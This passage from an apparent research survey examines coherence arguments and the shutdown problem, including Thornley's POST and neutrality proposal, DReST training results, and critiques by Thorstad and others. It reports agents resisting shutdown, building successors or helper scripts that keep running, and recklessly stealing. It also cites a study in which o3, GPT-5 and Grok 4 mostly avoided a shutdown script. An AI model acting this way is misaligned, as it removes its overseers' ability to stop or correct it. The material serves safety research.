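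This measure can't show whether an agent satisfies the coherence requirements on preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences could make the same bad trade every time and score 0, while one with consistent preferences could score close to 1 because its calculations are unreliable.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer. Longer attempts at the same question also had a higher share of variance than shorter ones, even though they were about as accurate.

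Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably.

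Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Averaging ten independent attempts reduces variance to a tenth. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average over ten attempts.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results give this some support on difficult tasks with known answers. They also warn that a more capable model may become consistently wrong if developers train it for the wrong objective. All the models they tested date from 2025, so the balance between these two kinds of failure could be different in later models.

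### What happens when a model reflects

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that behaves well only because it has never examined its highest-level goals. To complete long tasks, the model has to learn when to reconsider a failing plan. If it learns to reconsider any part of a plan whenever doing so would change its next action, it may eventually reconsider a goal that its developers wanted it to keep. This is dangerous only if the model would then change the goal.

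To study stepping back, the researchers had models start solving quadratic equations by factoring, then interrupted them to ask whether they should try another approach. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend another approach shortly before it switched to the quadratic formula. The older GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

The researchers then asked both models which of two cards they would rather have in the game Dominion, using 50 random sets of six cards. GPT-4's choices contained far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to keep or remove it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep it.

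This is the most direct evidence that reflection could remove incoherence, but Lucassen and colleagues call their results very preliminary. Neither model changed its preferences. Dominion also has a clear way to win, so a cycle in a model's preferences among cards is probably a mistake about strategy, which the model can correct without changing what it values.

Mazeika and colleagues ran a newer test that concerns values more directly. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. For example, a model that strongly prefers a cure for malaria to a pet parrot would be asked about a future in which it preferred the parrot. Larger models tended to disfavor a reversal more when the original preference was stronger.

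The two results are compatible, because a model could remove its cycles and still protect its strongest preferences. Both would also fit the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described, which judges changes to itself by its present goals. But Mazeika and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is another reason for caution, because a model's questionnaire answers may indicate dislike of an outcome that the model does nothing to avoid.

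### Excluding designs by competence

An argument can avoid the problem of removal by starting from what an agent can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a model of its environment, meaning estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof doesn't assume that the agent satisfies any axioms of rational preference.

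It works by giving the agent choices that reveal what it expects. Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. A researcher sets the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- start by turning left, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times
- start by turning right, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than k times

If k is 50, a competent robot turns right, because the door will almost certainly open more than 50 times. If k is 90, it turns left. The researcher tries different values of k and finds that the robot switches at about 70. From these choices alone, the researcher can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

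The theorem limits the error in such an estimate. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For example, suppose P is 0.7, n is 101 and the agent's chance of success is always at least 90 per cent of the best possible, so δ is 0.1. The error is then at most about 0.07. Agents that handle longer sequences or succeed more often must have more accurate models.

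The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough. The result covers an agent that randomises only if its chance of success is more than half of the best possible. Without this condition, the robot could toss a coin between left and right, succeed half the time whatever the value of k, and reveal nothing about the door.

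The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal any useful estimate of these probabilities. The theorem also doesn't require a separate component that represents the world. A huge stored table of good responses would count as containing a world model, because a researcher could recover the probabilities by querying it.

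The last step of this argument is easier than that of one based on coherence. Developers test whether agents can complete long and varied tasks, and they discard or retrain the ones that can't. They rarely check whether an agent's preferences form a cycle, and may never notice one. But the theorem doesn't support forecasts about what goals AI will have. The researcher gives the robot its goals, and the robot's choices reveal how often the door opens, regardless of what it would do without a goal.

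## A worked case: an agent that does not care when it is shut down

Developers want to build an agent that works well and doesn't care when they turn it off. For years, results about coherent preferences seemed to show that developers would rarely succeed. One proposed design avoids those results by giving up Completeness, so an analyst can use it to try the checks from start to finish.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. A corrigible system would also repair broken safety measures and ensure that any agents it builds behave the same way. Elliott Thornley (EJT) works on a narrower problem, the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent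 or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

### Why coherence seemed to exclude such an agent

An early proposal was utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at any sign of betrayal. The guard doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI has a reason to seize the detonator or control the guard. It would lose that reason if it didn't care whether the detonator went off.

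Developers could try to make an AI indifferent to shutdown by adding a correction to its utility function. If the AI expects a utility of 100 from continuing and 20 from shutting down, the correction adds 80 to shutting down, and it changes whenever those estimates change. The AI then gains nothing by blocking the shutdown button or by pressing it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the AI should want to keep the switch working even if it can modify itself.

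Armstrong's version doesn't achieve this. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that Armstrong's agents behave as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down, so they have no reason to keep the button connected and would start a ten-year investment on the evening before a planned shutdown. Soares and colleagues analysed several utility functions of this kind, could not show that any of them met all their requirements, and described the problem as "wide-open".

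Thornley's theorems of 2024 made the difficulty look general. They concern agents that satisfy six conditions, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out:

- How the agent ranks two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of something it likes more.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between two lotteries that it likes equally.
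- It predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about what happens as a result.

Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. Thornley also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

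This last result, like an earlier theorem by Soares and colleagues, assumes Completeness. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between shutting down today with 10 paperclips made and shutting down tomorrow with 12. If it finds a way to make a thirteenth paperclip tomorrow, it will prefer shutting down tomorrow and may resist shutdown today. If it instead finds a way to make an eleventh today, it will prefer shutting down today and may seek shutdown. It leaves the shutdown button alone only when it is exactly indifferent between the two options, which will rarely happen.

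### From incomplete preferences to neutrality

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferential gaps between shutdown times. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another only if both have the same length. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". An agent that wants paperclips would prefer a one-day run with 11 paperclips to a one-day run with 10, but it would have no preference between either of them and a two-day run with a million.

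Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if its choice varies at random. This raises an obvious worry, since an agent with no preference between long and short runs might toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley's argument that it won't has four steps:

1. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, or between lotteries that have no possible length in common.
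2. A competent agent never treats any shutdown time as impossible, whatever it does. If it gave some time a probability of zero, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept any bet against that time. Allowing and resisting shutdown therefore lead to the same possible times with different probabilities.
3. An agent that has no preference among several outcomes won't pay to make one of them likelier. Someone who has no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.
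4. The agent therefore won't pay to change the probabilities of different shutdown times.

Thornley calls this last property neutrality. More exactly, suppose two options have the same possible shutdown times. If one option is at least as good as the other given each of those times, and better given at least one, a neutral agent always chooses it.

Incomplete preferences are not enough for safety without step 3, the rule about bribes. Nau represented incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. For such an agent to have no preference between any short run and any long one, some of its functions must assign a very high value to long runs. Paying to delay shutdown would score higher on those functions, so the agent would have no preference against paying and might do it. Thornley expects training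 to instil the rule about bribes, because an assistant that spent its user's money to get the cup of coffee on the left instead of an identical one on the right would earn less reward.

### A choice between two shutdown times

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. It can shut down after step 1 or step 2. If it resists, it loses one paperclip and makes shutdown after step 2 much more likely.

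| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing it yields only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips whether it comes early (1 rather than 0) or late (3 rather than 2), so the neutral agent allows it, even though nobody would want the agent to have this goal.

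Neutrality does not rank two options when each is better for a different shutdown time. Suppose an agent can either take $1 for its user now, or invest and earn $3 in the next step if it is still running. Taking the $1 is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule from neutrality, transitivity and a weak form of Independence. For each option, the agent adds up the expected utilities given each shutdown time, ignoring how likely those times are. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can give some shutdown times more weight than others, but the agent's actions can't change those weights, so it behaves as if it were certain that it can't affect when it is shut down.

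### Whether a trader could exploit it

A trader might try to exploit the agent with the money pump for preferential gaps, but the agent can prevent this by sticking to a plan. The gaps also matter less once the agent is in use, because it then chooses only between lotteries with the same possible shutdown times, and under the adding-up rule its preferences over those lotteries are complete.

But the same rule violates Independence. Suppose an agent earns $2 in its first two steps, and a coin toss then decides what it can earn in the third. After a bad toss, it will run for a third step and earn nothing more. After a good toss, there is an 80 per cent chance that someone shuts it down before the third step, but it will earn another $3 if nobody does. It can cut the chance of shutdown to 20 per cent by spending 10 cents on resistance after a good toss.

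| Plan | Chance of early shutdown | Earnings if early | Average earnings if late | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never resist | 0.4 | $2.00 | $2.50 | 4.50 |
| Resist after a good toss | 0.1 | $1.90 | $3.29 | 5.19 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers the plan to resist because it adds profitable runs to those that end late. After a good toss, the unprofitable runs are no longer possible. Resisting then leaves the agent with $1.90 instead of $2.00 if shutdown comes early and $4.90 instead of $5.00 if it comes late, so it prefers not to resist. A trader could charge the agent a small fee to adopt the plan and another to drop it.

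An agent that looks ahead would refuse to pay the first fee, since it knows it would drop the plan. An agent that sticks to its plans would also avoid the second fee, but it would then resist shutdown. Developers therefore have to be careful about which kind of plan-keeping they train, because a general habit of keeping plans would defeat more money pumps but make the agent dangerous. The policy that protects preferential gaps is safe because it applies only when the agent has no preference between the options.

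The design passes the test for Completeness. It is more vulnerable to the argument for Independence, though that argument also assumes that the agent ignores its earlier plans.

The coin toss also makes the design fail the test for decision rules, because before the toss the agent would like to bind its later self to resist shutdown. An updateless version of the agent would pass, but only because it would carry out the plan to resist.

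### Whether neutrality rules out any behaviour

Neutrality forbids the agent from giving up anything it values to change the chances of different shutdown times, and an observer can check whether it does so. An analyst can fix the options in advance because shutdown times are easy to record. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so the agent can still care about being disabled in other ways. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot that will get the signal at step 5 whatever it does still has a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic, because waiting gives it 3 units of work for certain, while crossing at once gives it an even chance of 4 units or none, an average of 2.

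The guarantee covers only cases where resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could have put towards its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time and computing power. One exception is when the agent builds its paperclip factory on the most convenient site, and that site happens to be on top of the shutdown button. Having several separate ways to shut the agent down should deal with this.

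A more worrying exception arises if surviving is evidence of the agent's power. Suppose an agent that resists and is still running concludes that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. In the earlier table, resisting would then score 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown would score 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent would resist. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would probably fail. This is plausible, but it depends on the agent's beliefs, which neutrality doesn't constrain.

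Neutral agents are also reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. The chance of early shutdown is 99 per cent if it steals and 1 per cent if it works, and it will earn another $100 if it keeps running. On average, working earns the user about $100 and stealing about $3. The neutral agent steals because doing so brings in $2 rather than $1 if shutdown comes early, and $102 rather than $101 if it comes late. Thornley answers that the agent will let its developers shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This helps only if they can repair the damage from the first theft.

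So the design passes this test, with some exceptions. If an agent is neutral about when it is shut down, we can clearly predict whether it will resist shutdown, but it could still behave badly in many other ways.

### Whether it would build successors that resist

Before the coin toss, the agent could build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss goes well. If the robot is free, the agent will build it, because average earnings given late shutdown rise from $2.50 to $3.33 and earnings given early shutdown stay at $2. At a price of $1, the robot isn't worth building. If the agent gives the two shutdown times equal weight, it will build any robot that costs less than about 42 cents. Neutrality is not reflectively stable, because a neutral agent will sometimes approve a successor that lacks it.

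Thornley calls this managing the news, a problem that Soares and colleagues had found in earlier proposals. Thornley doubts it will matter much in practice, because developers can make such robots expensive and a neutral agent won't spend extra to hide what it is doing. If building the robot openly is slightly cheaper but leads to immediate shutdown 99 per cent of the time, the agent still builds it openly, so its operators will probably notice. This defence fails if secrecy adds no expense.

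An agent might also build helpers simply to get more work done. Thornley expects it to copy itself, because copying is easy and produces neutral copies, while training a different kind of agent would give it an alignment problem of its own. But a helper could be as simple as a short script that restarts a server, and that could keep a task going after the agent has obeyed the signal. Carey and Everitt's formal model in *Human Control* (2023) allows for this by separating an AI's decision to obey from whether the system and all its subagents have shut down. POST concerns only the agent's own shutdown, so developers would need another safeguard for its helpers.

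The design fails the strict version of the successor test, and whether it passes in practice depends on how many resources helpers require. The tests based on proof and self-prediction give no separate reason to exclude it. The agent weighs probabilities, so it doesn't need to prove that a successor is safe. It also doesn't need to predict its own choices exactly, as long as it gives every shutdown time some probability.

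### Whether training can produce it

Ordinary training pushes an agent towards whichever run length earns more reward. To prevent this, Thornley and others use a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent repeats the same task several times without remembering its earlier attempts. On attempt i, it receives this reward for collecting a coin of value c:

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

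Here m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of possible lengths, n is how many times it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths and two attempts, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. If it chooses the same length twice, it earns 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin each time, it earns about 2.00 on average. It doesn't remember its first choice, so it can't alternate on purpose, and choosing at random is its best policy.

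*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tried this reward on very simple agents that collected coins on a grid. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins efficiently within each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models and tested them on tasks they hadn't seen in training.

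They measured neutrality by how unpredictable the agent's choice of length was. An agent that chooses between two lengths equally often scores 1, one that always chooses the same length scores 0, and one that chooses the same length 79 per cent of the time scores about 0.75. They measured usefulness as the share of coins the agent collected out of those available at the length it chose.

| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, DReST |
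|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO algorithm) | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Grid agent (A2C algorithm) | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

For the two language models, "ordinary training" refers to the model before DReST training. The ordinarily trained grid agents did better than the DReST agents on their training grids but worse on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting at random kept the DReST agents from memorising their training grids.

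These scores show that the models learned what they were rewarded for. A harder test in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* checked whether they would also refuse to accept lower scores to delay shutdown, which nobody had trained them to do. In one question, a model writing a mayor's speech has a 60 per cent chance of early shutdown. The speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but the work involved lowers both scores by a point. This would raise the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would do it, but a neutral one would not.

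Over 500 such questions, DReST training cut Qwen's average probability of paying for a later shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which paying was the likelier answer fell from 59 to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 to 0 per cent for Llama. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, where delaying shutdown meant influencing a human overseer, the rate fell from 91 to 47 per cent.

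This is good evidence that the training generalises in the direction the theory predicts. But a neutral agent should never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and a model that samples its answers from these probabilities would still do so between a fifth and a third of the time. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at both times. It may have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown, which is different from being neutral about it. The models also only chose from short menus, and Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's answers to such questions may not predict how it works on a task.

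The measure of usefulness also misses a loss to the user. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by David Thorstad, compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would have more money that way whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning is flawed because not paying makes jail more likely. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 1,000. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin gets a perfect score for usefulness but collects about 500 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 1,000. Thornley discusses an older puzzle of the same kind, about whether to pay someone to protect a parked car, and argues that a neutral agent's reasoning avoids this mistake because the agent has no preference for the long run. This defends the agent's rationality, but its user still gets about 500 fewer coins on average.

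Training can therefore produce something close to the design in small models with simple choices. Nobody has yet shown that it works for agents carrying out long tasks, and Cullen and colleagues list this as future work.

### Ranking obedience above every task

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also give up Completeness, but for a different reason. In their model, the incomplete preferences belong to the human a robot is trying to help. If the robot's designers force that person to choose between options they can't compare, the person's answers will vary and make them look irrational. A robot that is certain about what the person wants will then never defer to them. The remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options.

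For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a robot that cares about obeying. Suppose it gets a bonus of 100 for following a shutdown instruction and up to 10 for each task it completes. With eleven tasks left, it could gain 110 by ignoring the instruction. A larger bonus would still be outweighed if enough tasks remained, and an infinite one would make the differences between tasks irrelevant. They therefore have the robot compare options first by whether they follow the instruction, and consider the tasks only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of success at the tasks makes up for disobedience.

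This design violates Continuity, the axiom with the weakest money-pump argument, so coherence gives little reason to exclude it. But "requires" in the title is too strong, because a large enough finite bonus works whenever there is a limit on how much the remaining tasks could be worth. If there is always some small chance that a shutdown command won't get through, strict priority would also make the robot give up any amount of useful work to reduce that chance slightly. Benavoli and colleagues see a similar difficulty with a rule against killing, which might stop a robot from ever driving a car, but they think shutdown instructions are clear enough to avoid it.

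Their robot also has to value obedience correctly. They accept that this would be hard to learn from people's choices, and suggest building it in. Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where developers have failed to give an agent such values.

### Whether the agent would stop if asked

Thorstad questions whether anyone needs such unusual designs. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI that is asked to shut down learns that its operators fear a bad outcome, and may then expect less from continuing. An AI that cares about people's wishes also has a direct reason to obey, so it wouldn't satisfy the condition of caring only about results.

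Experiments with models from 2025 give this some support. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When a prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that this instruction took priority over all others.

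*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI that shares its user's goals may still avoid shutdown, even when the user is perfectly rational, if the two have different information. An assistant that can see something its user can't may do better by the user's own standards if it doesn't give the user a chance to stop it.

Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that AI systems would ignore an urgent warning. But an agent that expects such a warning could act before it comes, for example by disconnecting the button, and the theorem does cover that case. Thorstad has to reply that the agent will care enough about people's wishes not to do this. If developers can count on that, neutrality has a drawback and little benefit, but otherwise it may still stop an agent with bad goals from using resources to keep itself running.
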